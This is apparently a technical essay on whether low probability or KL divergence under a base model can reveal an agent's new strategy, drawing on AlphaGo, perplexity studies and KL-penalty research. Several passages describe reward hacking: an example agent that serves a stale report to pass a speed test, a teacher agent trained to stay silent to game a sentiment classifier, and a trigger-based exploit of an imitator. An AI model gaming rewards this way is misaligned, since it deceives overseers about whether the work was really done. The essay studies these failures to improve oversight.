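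The training method affects the score too. Meng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, changed the distribution at many more positions than RL did. An agent trained this way could look further from the base model partly because it copies the style of its examples.

### When the reasoning drifts into odd language

RL on tasks with checkable answers can make an agent's wording much stranger than these comparisons suggest. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects examples from recent models. One is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which is in "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models. A translator from Claudish to plain English renders this as "Only owners can merge." The rule is ordinary, but the Claudish version is probably much less likely under a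 base model than the plain one.

Other reasoning is harder to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. During an evaluation of GPT-5, the research organisation METR found reasoning that included the line "Ear illusions" between fragments of punctuation. Such text may still help the model, because Jose found in 2025 that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance. A researcher who assumes these passages are only wording and deletes them before scoring may therefore remove part of the reasoning that led to the agent's plan.

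Sullivan and Koller trace the drift to what the training rewards. If the reward depends only on the final answer, reasoning that reaches the same answer earns the same reward, whether or not a person could read it. They measure drift as the KL divergence of human language from the model, and prove that training on such a reward sets no upper limit on drift, while supervised fine-tuning does because its examples come from a fixed distribution.

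They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This result is less about language than it sounds, because the reward is highest when the model always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so their divergence from such a model is infinite even if the model writes perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they count this as language drift too.

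The proofs show only that drift can happen. To see when it does, the researchers trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with five runs of RL and five of supervised fine-tuning for each. They then showed three other models parts of each solution, without the question, and asked them to guess the solution's final answer. Reasoning counted as more legible if these models needed less of it to guess correctly.

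Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was less legible after RL than after fine-tuning. Their base models had answered only about 8% and 3% of the problems correctly, so RL had to teach them something new. The Qwen base model had already answered about 61% correctly, and its reasoning was almost equally legible after either kind of training. This suggests that odd language appears mainly on tasks the base model can't already do. An agent is also most likely to need a new strategy on those tasks, so odd wording and new strategies may often occur together without one being evidence of the other.

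The experiment is small. Its models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was easy for only one of them. The measure also depends on more than language, because an answer stated late in a solution is harder to guess from a partial text. However, different RL runs of the same Llama or Gemma model could follow one another's reasoning less well than the fine-tuned runs could. If each run develops its own style, a researcher can't measure "RL style" once and subtract it from every agent's score.

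### Does the effect of wording average out?

Odd phrases and plain ones might balance out over thousands of tokens, leaving a score that reflects the strategy. A mathematical result seems to support this. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove that average surprisal converges to entropy even when choices aren't independent, including in a language model's text. This convergence defines the typical set.

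However, this holds only if the model that scores the text also wrote it. Mudireddy and colleagues give an example with two writers, each of whom draws every token independently from a fixed distribution. If the tokens come from $\alpha$ and we score them with $\beta$, the average surprisal converges to the entropy of $\alpha$ plus its KL divergence from $\beta$. Lengthening the text doesn't remove that divergence from the average. An agent that consistently writes in shorthand is like the writer who uses $\alpha$, so its style affects the score of every page. This doesn't always raise the surprisal, because a very repetitive style has low entropy, which may more than offset the divergence.

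Averaging over tokens shrinks the effect of the strategy faster than it shrinks random variation in wording. Suppose that choosing C instead of A adds 6.4 nats once, however long the trajectory is, and that the agent's style adds 0.05 nats per token. Suppose also that the surprisal of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The averages per token are then as follows.

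| Length | Random variation in wording | Agent's style | C instead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.2 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.064 nats |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.02 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.00064 nats |

At 100 tokens, the strategy has slightly more effect than the style, but random variation hides both. The style's effect is clear by 10,000 tokens, when the strategy has almost no effect on the average. Using the total instead doesn't help, because the strategy still adds only 6.4 nats over 10,000 tokens, while the style adds 500 and the random variation has a standard deviation of 200.

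A strategy would remain visible in a long trajectory if it required unusual decisions throughout, because its surprisal would grow with length too. A researcher could also score the agent on many separate jobs, with a new choice of strategy each time. This would average out random variation but not a consistent style. Over 100 jobs in the earlier example, an agent that adds an index in odd wording has a total surprisal of 7,050 nats, compared with 4,690 for one that serves the previous day's report in plain wording. Scoring more jobs would therefore only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

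## When has low probability marked a new strategy?

The clearest examples come from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A move is a point on the grid, so players can't word the same move in different ways. The nearest thing to rewording is rotating or reflecting the whole board, which gives eight equivalent versions of a position that are easy to list.

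Go also has the archive of human choices that open-ended tasks lack. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind used such an archive to build its Go program, AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online server called KGS. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability. On positions it hadn't seen in training, its top choice matched the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The network resembles a base model that scores an agent, except that it learned only from records of the task itself.

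### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 9.2 nats. On Google Arts & Culture, the professional player Fan Hui explains that this was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a player was to select the move, so the figure probably came from the human-move network.

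AlphaGo chose the move because other parts of the program rated it highly. One was a value network, which estimates from a position who will win. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. The program also played quick simulated games from the position to the end and noted the winner. It combined the two results into one estimate,

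$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\, v(s) + \lambda z,$$

where $v(s)$ is the value network's estimate for position $s$, $z$ is the result of the simulated game, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of each. Equal weights worked best.

The human-move network mainly decided where the program looked. AlphaGo explored possible continuations thousands of times, and at each step followed the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

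Here $Q$ is the average of the estimates $V$ found so far after that move, $P$ is the move's probability under the human-move network, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus $u$ favours moves that people would play, but it shrinks as the search tries them. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets the same bonus as a 50% move that the search has tried 4,999 times. Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that move 37 must therefore have had a very high $Q$ to make up for its low probability.

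The value estimates weren't completely free of human influence, because the quick simulations used a simpler network that had also learned from human games. But they predicted who would win rather than how often people play a move. They therefore gave a reason to think move 37 was good, whereas its low probability showed only that it was unusual.

Human probabilities were still useful for suggesting moves. When Silver and colleagues replaced the human-move network in the search with a stronger one improved through self-play, AlphaGo played worse. They suggest the reason is that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one.

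Without a measure of value, an observer can't easily tell an inspired move from a blunder. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had this difficulty with an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game, which looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). AlphaGo won the game, but that doesn't settle the question, since a strong player can win despite a bad move.

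### Move 78

In game four, two games after AlphaGo played move 37, Lee Sedol played move 78, which was just as unlikely under the model of human players. Google DeepMind gives both moves a 1 in 10,000 chance and says that move 78 helped Lee win. The probabilities alone could not show which move a machine had made.

A person playing such a move doesn't show that the network was wrong. If its probabilities were calibrated and each of the 30 million KGS positions had exactly one move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, players would have chosen such a move about 3,000 times. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and most of them are poor. If 249 of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, players would choose one of them in about 2.5% of positions, or nearly four times in a 150-move game. That is an extreme case, but it shows that individually improbable moves can be fairly common as a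 group.

The archive is also large enough to check such low probabilities. A researcher could collect the moves that the network rated at about 1 in 10,000 and count how often people played them. With an expected count of 3,000, chance would usually shift the result by only about 2%. The 57% accuracy figure doesn't provide this check, because it covers only the network's top choice in each position.

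The 1 in 10,000 figure also depends on whose games the network learned from. The AlphaGo paper calls the KGS moves expert moves, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the later paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, labels the same data as amateur games. It reports that a newer network trained on KGS predicted 60.4% of moves in other KGS games but only 54.3% in professional games. So the 1 in 10,000 figure may be a better estimate for amateurs on a website than for someone of Lee's strength.

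Even the value of move 78 is open to dispute. In a talk in June 2016, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, said that a corrected version of the program would respond correctly to the move and keep its lead. The move may have worked because the version that played the game misjudged it. Its low probability could have contributed, since AlphaGo's search spent little time on moves with low probability under its human-move network.

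### Predicting people and beating them

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It started with random moves and improved by playing itself. To see what human data would have added, the developers trained a second network with the same architecture on the KGS games. They then tested how well each predicted the moves and the winners of professional games:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
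|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-taught for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The self-taught networks also predicted the winner with less error, although a sentence in the paper's text states the opposite.

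The difference in move-prediction accuracy is only 5.3 percentage points, small compared with the difference in playing strength. A program that had never seen a human game chose the same move as the professional about half the time. Much of this agreement seems to come from good play itself, so a high probability under a human model doesn't show that an agent learned its behaviour from people.

More training also didn't take AlphaGo Zero further from human play. The larger network, which trained for over ten times as long as the smaller one, matched professional moves slightly more often. It also beat AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master was an earlier version that had won all 60 of its games against top professionals. We therefore can't use distance from human play to measure how much an agent has improved.

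These percentages count agreement on single moves, and a disagreement may only mean that two moves are equally good. Stronger evidence of new strategies comes from joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered five common joseki but eventually preferred variations that nobody had known before. A probability alone wouldn't have shown that these variations were new. Experts could tell because players had studied and recorded corner play thoroughly enough to compare each sequence with known ones.

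### Did new moves make people better?

After AlphaGo, human players began to try unfamiliar moves earlier in their games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They measured novelty by comparing each game with previous games in the database instead of using a model's probabilities. A game's novel move was the first to produce a sequence that no previous game had opened with, and the earlier it came, the more novel the game. If a previous game had opened with the same nine moves but none had opened with the same ten, move 10 was the novel one.

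They measured the quality of each move separately, using KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move it considered best. A move that lowered that chance by 2 percentage points compared with the best one scored 98 out of 100.

The next table gives average quality relative to familiar moves before the arrival of superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The units are percentage points of winning chance, calculated from the study's regression:

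| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before 2016, professionals played worse moves on average when they left the known sequences. Afterwards, both familiar and novel moves improved, but novel moves improved nearly twice as much, which almost closed the gap in quality. Novel moves were not better than familiar ones on average in either period, even among some of the best players in the world.

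By this measure, a game can easily be new without containing a new strategy. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game, but most of those players were presumably following familiar plans in a slightly different order or position. Applied to agents, the same measure would count practically every long trajectory as novel, including one that adds an ordinary index for the nightly report.

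Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised the programs' moves. They excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's best choice, and the rest still improved after 2016. They also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database and dated them just before the change, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty stayed nearly the same. Players seem to have learned something they could apply to positions they had never studied.

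But the study compares two periods, and players' training also changed in other ways between them. For instance, players could now practise against the programs. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. The study does suggest that any human reference should state the period it covers. If professionals adopt a move that hardly anyone played in 2015, a network trained on games from 2015 will keep giving it a low probability, even though it is no longer unusual.

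### Do surprising papers contain new ideas?

In text, unlike in Go, a score doesn't apply to a single move, and wording can affect it. In the largest test, Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used five language models to score the abstracts of more than 2 million scientific papers. Each paper appeared after the scoring model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised it.

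They asked 11 scientists to name papers that had surprised their field and papers that hadn't. They also scored papers from three lists of notable research in 2024, and papers that journals had retracted. These are the average perplexities under two of the models, where a higher number means less probable text:

| Papers | OLMo-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Named as surprising by scientists | 16.22 | 13.20 |
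| *Nature*'s ten people who shaped science | 14.70 | 12.25 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*'s fascinating findings | 14.55 | 12.19 |
| *Physics World*'s breakthroughs | 13.74 | 11.02 |
| Retracted papers | 12.70 | 11.99 |
| All journal papers | 10.58 | 9.19 |
| Named as unsurprising by scientists | 10.38 | 9.63 |

Papers that experts found surprising had less probable abstracts. The samples are small (33 papers named as surprising, 20 as unsurprising and another 33 from the three lists), but the pattern held across models. Retracted papers also had well above average perplexity, and under Llama 3 8B their perplexity was higher than that of the physics breakthroughs. An evaluator who selected papers by perplexity would therefore find more breakthroughs and more retractions.

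The journals that published the papers show the same split. In the natural and social sciences, papers with higher perplexity were more likely to appear in the top 5% of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, and also more likely to appear in the bottom 5%. Using the lowest of the estimates from the different models, if a paper starts with a 5% chance of each outcome, raising the logarithm of its perplexity by one unit would increase its chance of a top journal to 8.3% and of a bottom journal to 8.0%. More than 80% of such papers would still appear in between.

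Reviewers disagreed more about the improbable papers and were often less confident in their ratings. Average ratings rose only slightly with perplexity. In a sample of 8,005 conference papers, the correlation was as low as 0.03 for one of the models, which means that perplexity explained less than 0.1% of the variation in ratings. Perplexity was therefore a very weak indicator of a paper's quality.

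In the arts and humanities, the relationship between perplexity and journal rank reversed. The same increase in perplexity would reduce the chance of publication in a top journal from 5% to under 2% and raise the chance of publication in a bottom journal to about 16%. Zhang and Evans conclude that the humanities don't reward surprise the way science does. But perplexity may also measure something different in those fields. An abstract can be improbable because the author writes awkwardly or discusses an obscure text, and editors may respond to that instead of to the originality of the argument.

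### Was it the idea or the wording?

Zhang and Evans tested whether perplexity reflects wording rather than meaning by replacing up to ten words in each of 1,000 paper abstracts with synonyms from a dictionary database. Perplexity settled less than half a standard deviation from its original value, so they argue that it mostly reflects meaning.

This test is weaker than it sounds, because half a standard deviation is a substantial change for replacing at most ten words, and the rest of the abstract kept its author's style, sentence structure and technical vocabulary. A more demanding test would have several people rewrite each abstract from scratch, then compare the variation between versions of the same abstract with the variation between papers.

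The difference between surprising and unsurprising papers is also large for a single idea to explain. Under OLMo-7B it is roughly 0.45 nats per token, or about 110 nats over a 250-token abstract. In Zhang and Evans's illustration of the measure, Llama 3 8B gives the start of "distortions" a probability of about 2 in a million, a surprisal of 13 nats. An abstract would need eight equally improbable tokens to account for the difference. Some papers may well have that many unexpected concepts, but unusual vocabulary throughout the text could have the same effect.

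This example also shows how hard it is to separate an idea from its wording. The improbable word is part of "distortions-sensitive", which follows "As the solution, the". The method may be new, but the English is also unusual, and a native speaker might have introduced the same method in wording more probable under the model.

Zhang and Evans also found that words such as "discover", "paradigm" and "unprecedented" were more frequent in high-perplexity papers, and "confirm", "compare" and "validation" in low-perplexity ones. This fits their interpretation, but these words are authors' claims about their own work, and an agent could also describe an ordinary index as an unprecedented solution.

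Zhang and Evans acknowledge that the abstract of a paper presenting a breakthrough in experimental technique or a valuable new dataset might not have high perplexity.

### Rarity and originality

Low probability alone can't show that a strategy is new, because random noise and mistakes also lower probability. If an agent adds 50 random letters to its notes, the total surprisal rises by at least 163 nats on average, whatever model scores them. That is far more than the difference in surprisal between an ordinary fix and one that people almost never use. If an agent misspells a column name when it adds the index, and the base model gives the misspelling a probability of 1 in 100,000, the error adds 11.5 nats even though the strategy the agent intended was ordinary.

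Psychologists have a similar problem when they score tests of creativity. One common test asks people to think of uses for a brick. A scorer may count an answer as original if few other people gave it, but the result depends heavily on the size of the group. An answer that 1% of people would give has a 61% chance of being unique in a group of 50, but would appear about ten times in a group of 1,000. Scoring by rarity also rewards nonsense, since hardly anyone proposes using a brick as a telephone. For this reason, psychologists usually define a creative idea as both original and useful.

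We can rule out noise by checking whether examples make the behaviour easier to predict. Reading a million random strings doesn't help anyone guess the next one, but people who have seen a new method a few times can recognise where it applies. The Go professionals showed this kind of learning when their own moves improved in positions they couldn't have memorised.

However, a base model also gets better at predicting an agent's private shorthand after reading a few pages of it, and the same is true of a habit like resubmitting yesterday's report. This improvement shows that the agent's output has a pattern and isn't just noise, but the pattern may be only in the wording, or the strategy may be a bad one. An evaluator still has to check what the agent did and whether it worked.

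### What made the Go examples convincing

In Go, low probability could support a claim about a new strategy because each position had a fixed set of legal moves, a large archive showed what people had played, and the rules provided a measure of success that didn't depend on how common a move was. The archive wasn't perfectly matched, as the difference between amateurs and professionals shows, but its games were played under the same rules.

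| | Go move | Scientific abstract | Fix for the nightly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | A fixed set of legal moves | Any text | Any series of commands and notes |
| Human record | Millions of recorded positions | Published papers, but few of the ideas that researchers rejected | Few complete records of similar jobs |
| Separate measure of value | Who wins | Reviews, journals, awards and retractions | Tests of speed and correctness |

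For the papers, the only usable measure was the measure of value, and it was rough, since a prestigious journal can publish a poor paper. The results were therefore weaker. Perplexity was associated with experts' judgements of surprise, but it couldn't separate new ideas from unusual writing, or good papers from bad ones.

A carefully designed test could be a good measure of value for the nightly report. A test that checks only whether the report runs in under five minutes would accept a copy of yesterday's report. A better test would change a sales figure in the database and check that tonight's report changes with it. It would reject the copy, whatever probability the base model assigned it, and accept any fix that keeps the figures correct and meets the time limit.

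Such a test can establish that an unfamiliar fix works, but the evaluator still needs evidence of engineers' practice to establish that they rarely use it. A low base-model probability is at most a reason to look for that evidence.

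## Can an agent act strangely while staying close to the base model?

An agent that serves yesterday's report every night (strategy C) can have a smaller KL divergence from the base model than an agent that adds an ordinary index but writes in slightly unusual prose. The divergence sums changes in strategy and wording, and a complete change of strategy may contribute less than a slight change in style.

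### How many nats does a strategy cost?

If each text carries out exactly one strategy, the chain rule splits the divergence between the agent $P$ and the base model $Q$ into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z) \,\|\, Q(z)\big)}_{\text{strategy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid z) \,\|\, Q(y \mid z)\big)\big]}_{\text{wording}}.$$

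Here $z$ is the strategy and $y$ is the text. The first part compares how often the agent and the base model choose each strategy. The second compares their wording once the strategy is fixed.

Suppose the base model picks strategy C, serving old figures, once in 1,000 attempts, and the agent always picks it. The strategy part is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, for the whole task, however long the trajectory is. A second agent chooses strategies exactly as the base model does, but its style adds 0.02 nats per token, so the wording part comes to 40 nats over 2,000 tokens. A limit of 10 nats on the total would permit the agent that always serves old figures and rule out the one with the odd style.

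The divergence is even smaller if the agent chooses C only some of the time. An agent that chooses C in half of its attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base model, has a divergence of 2.8 nats. If it chooses C in a tenth of its attempts, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

Nobody needs to train a model to get this effect. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws $n$ attempts from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. The base model wrote every attempt, so the wording stays ordinary. To find the divergence, let $u$ be the share of the base model's attempts that score lower than a given one. For a random attempt, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

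$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If attempts can tie, this is an upper bound. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is 5.9 nats. If the score depends only on speed, C scores highest whenever it appears, which happens in 63% of batches of 1,000. With batches of 5,000, that share rises to 99.3%, while the bound rises only to 7.5 nats.

### What the KL penalty leaves unchanged

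Training with a KL penalty can have a similar result. The best policy $\pi^*$ under a penalty of weight $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $r$ is the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. They also explain that, without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

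If the reward depends only on the strategy, the formula gives the odds of C against A, the index:

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_0(C)}{\pi_0(A)}\, e^{(r_C - r_A)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model gives A 60% and C 0.1%, and C scores one point more because it is faster. With a penalty weight of 0.2, A is still four times as likely as C, but with a weight of 0.1, C is 37 times as likely as A. A rare plan can therefore stay rare over a range of penalty weights, then quickly become the most likely choice as the weight falls further.

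In this calculation, the trained agent words C exactly as the base model would, because every way of writing C earns the same reward and the reward factor cancels when we compare two of them. A reader makes the same point informally in a reply to the online post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*. The reader expects the penalty to work mostly at the level of sentences, where it prevents gibberish. The agent could still write long, natural paragraphs that lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend.

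Korbak and colleagues also consider requirements that an output either meets or fails. Their target policy then excludes the failures and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest. Suppose 5% of the base model's attempts get the report under five minutes, including every attempt that uses C. C's share rises from 0.1% to 2%, and the target policy's KL divergence from the base model is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Shortcuts make up a larger share of successful attempts on harder tasks. If only 0.2% of attempts pass, still including all those that use C, then C accounts for half of them and the divergence is 6.2 nats.

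### Rare actions and heavy tails

KL divergence is an average over the agent's own choices, so an action the agent rarely takes adds little to it. With a limit of one nat, an agent could spend about 6% of its choices on an action whose base-model probability is one in a billion.

A quantilizer doesn't have this weakness, because it limits how much the probability of any single action can grow. Taylor, writing online as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, places quantilizers and the KL penalty in one family. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

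$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and the best policy follows the exponential formula above. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$, and the best policy is a quantilizer. With a limit of one nat on this logarithm, the one-in-a-billion action could become at most 2.7 times as likely.

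The stricter limit also restricts useful behaviour. Taylor imagines an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. It usually fails when it imitates people, so a quantilizer built on that imitation usually fails too. With a lower order, the agent may solve the puzzle, but not necessarily as a person would. The same could happen with the nightly report if the base model rarely completes the job. MIRI notes that Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. *When to use quantilization*, an online analysis, concludes that quantilizers are the best choice when some fairly common actions do much better than imitation, and that plain imitation is better otherwise.

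With some kinds of reward, an occasional extreme action is enough to defeat a KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the measured reward into true usefulness plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high measured reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the base model and being no more useful than it.

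For example, suppose the base model earns an erroneous reward of $x$ or more with probability $1/x^2$. An agent that aims for 1,000 points in 1% of its attempts gains about 10 points on average and diverges from the base model by 0.08 nats. An agent that aims for a million points once in 100,000 attempts gains the same average but diverges by only 0.00015 nats. If the probability were $e^{-x}$ instead, both agents would diverge by about 10 nats.

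Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings of text. Most of their samples looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but a policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. They prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy as useful as we like. They doubt that real errors are independent, but they note that many other kinds of policy score as well as the disastrous ones, so training might not find the disastrous ones. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail on the nightly report, rules out this particular failure.

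### The teacher that learned to say nothing

A base model only imitates people, so an agent that stays close to the model may still be far from people. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the agent's divergence from the model and the model's divergence from people can both be small while the agent's divergence from people is infinite. Cohen and colleagues also show how an agent could exploit even an ideal imitator.

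Their imitator assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the human record. A program of length $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more, and the imitator then updates these weights on what people did. For any program $\nu$ that predicts people well, we can write another program, $\nu'$, that copies $\nu$ until some event first happens and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward. The event might be a night when the sales database exceeds a billion rows.

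The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$, which describe the event, the reward, the target score and a search procedure. Its starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of human data changes that ratio. When the event happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is on pursuing reward. If $\xi$ is the imitator and $\pi^*$ the reward-seeking policy, then for any sequence of actions $a$,

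$$\xi(a) \geq 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi^*(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \xi) \leq \Delta \ln 2.$$

The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the agent could pursue reward for the rest of its existence while departing from the base model by a total of 21 nats, even if the people in the record would never have acted that way.

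More training data helps only because more of the simple events have then already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows extraordinarily slowly. They give the comparison of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The agent can also wait for a new event. Divergence adds up over time, so an agent that behaves like the base model for a year still has its whole divergence allowance left when something new happens.

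An experiment to test for this effect used Mixtral, an open base model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a classifier gave the agent a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The agent was also built on Mixtral, and its design kept its total divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

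With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, worth 0.5 points each. The teacher used most of its nats in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral assigns a high probability to another, and continued silence adds little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which used nats only once and left room for more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or force silence every time, but it still used almost its whole allowance to make silence more likely.

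GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same limits on total divergence, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat limit and rose with the 20-nat limit. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

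They also argue that the silent teacher is further from real conversations than from Mixtral. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, an agent that is nearly always silent diverges from real conversations by more than 10 nats.

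This is a guess about the data, since they didn't count such conversations. It also requires the teacher to be silent almost every time. If the teacher were silent in only half of its conversations, a share of one in 22,000 would imply a divergence of 4.3 nats. Mixtral also learned from documents, which may include unfilled worksheets and scripts with nothing after a speaker's name. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference between documents and conversations rather than from a difference between Mixtral and its training data.

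Cohen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence in their paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. No computer could run their ideal imitator, Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the whole effect, and the experiment didn't test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. But the agent in the experiment did steer a base model into a simple pattern for a small initial penalty and then stay there.

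The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible model of people assigns to it. If one such model assigns zero probability to engineers serving yesterday's report, the imitator gives C a probability of zero. As long as the true description of people is among the credible models, an agent's divergence from people can't exceed its divergence from this imitator. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

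A learned reference can also have the opposite fault and assign too little variance to its predictions in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a simulated hand. Away from the demonstrations, the networks' predicted variance shrank even though their predictions were poor. In their setting, the penalty depends on the squared gap between the agent's action and the reference's prediction, divided by the reference's variance. If the reference's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, the same gap counts 100 times as much, and the penalty pulls the agent strongly towards a poor prediction. So in a situation that people never faced, the divergence may be small because the reference rules out too little, or large because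 the reference's variance is too low.

### Ordinary actions with unusual outcomes

An agent can also reach strange outcomes through steps that each look normal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated insulin pump. The true goal is the patient's health, but the training reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. One policy stayed close to the reference policy at each step, giving only slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

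They therefore compared two kinds of penalty. One measures the divergence between the agent's and the reference policy's actions in the same state. The other measures the divergence between their occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and what it does there. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in three simulations, using the penalty weight that worked best for each method. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

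| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions reached | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |

In the glucose simulation, the action penalty prevented the disaster but left the patient no better off than the reference policy did. The penalty on the states and actions the agent reached gave a large improvement. In the traffic simulation, the two penalties did about equally well.

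The action penalty in these simulations is an average over steps, and a small average can add up to a large total over many steps. Suppose an agent decides whether to discard each of 1,000 damaged sales records. Engineers and the base model discard 1% of them, and the agent discards 3% because a smaller table loads faster. Each decision has a divergence of only 0.013 nats. But the agent discards about 30 records where an engineer would discard about 10, and fewer than one engineer in a million would discard that many. The total divergence is 13 nats, which is large enough to show that something is unusual.

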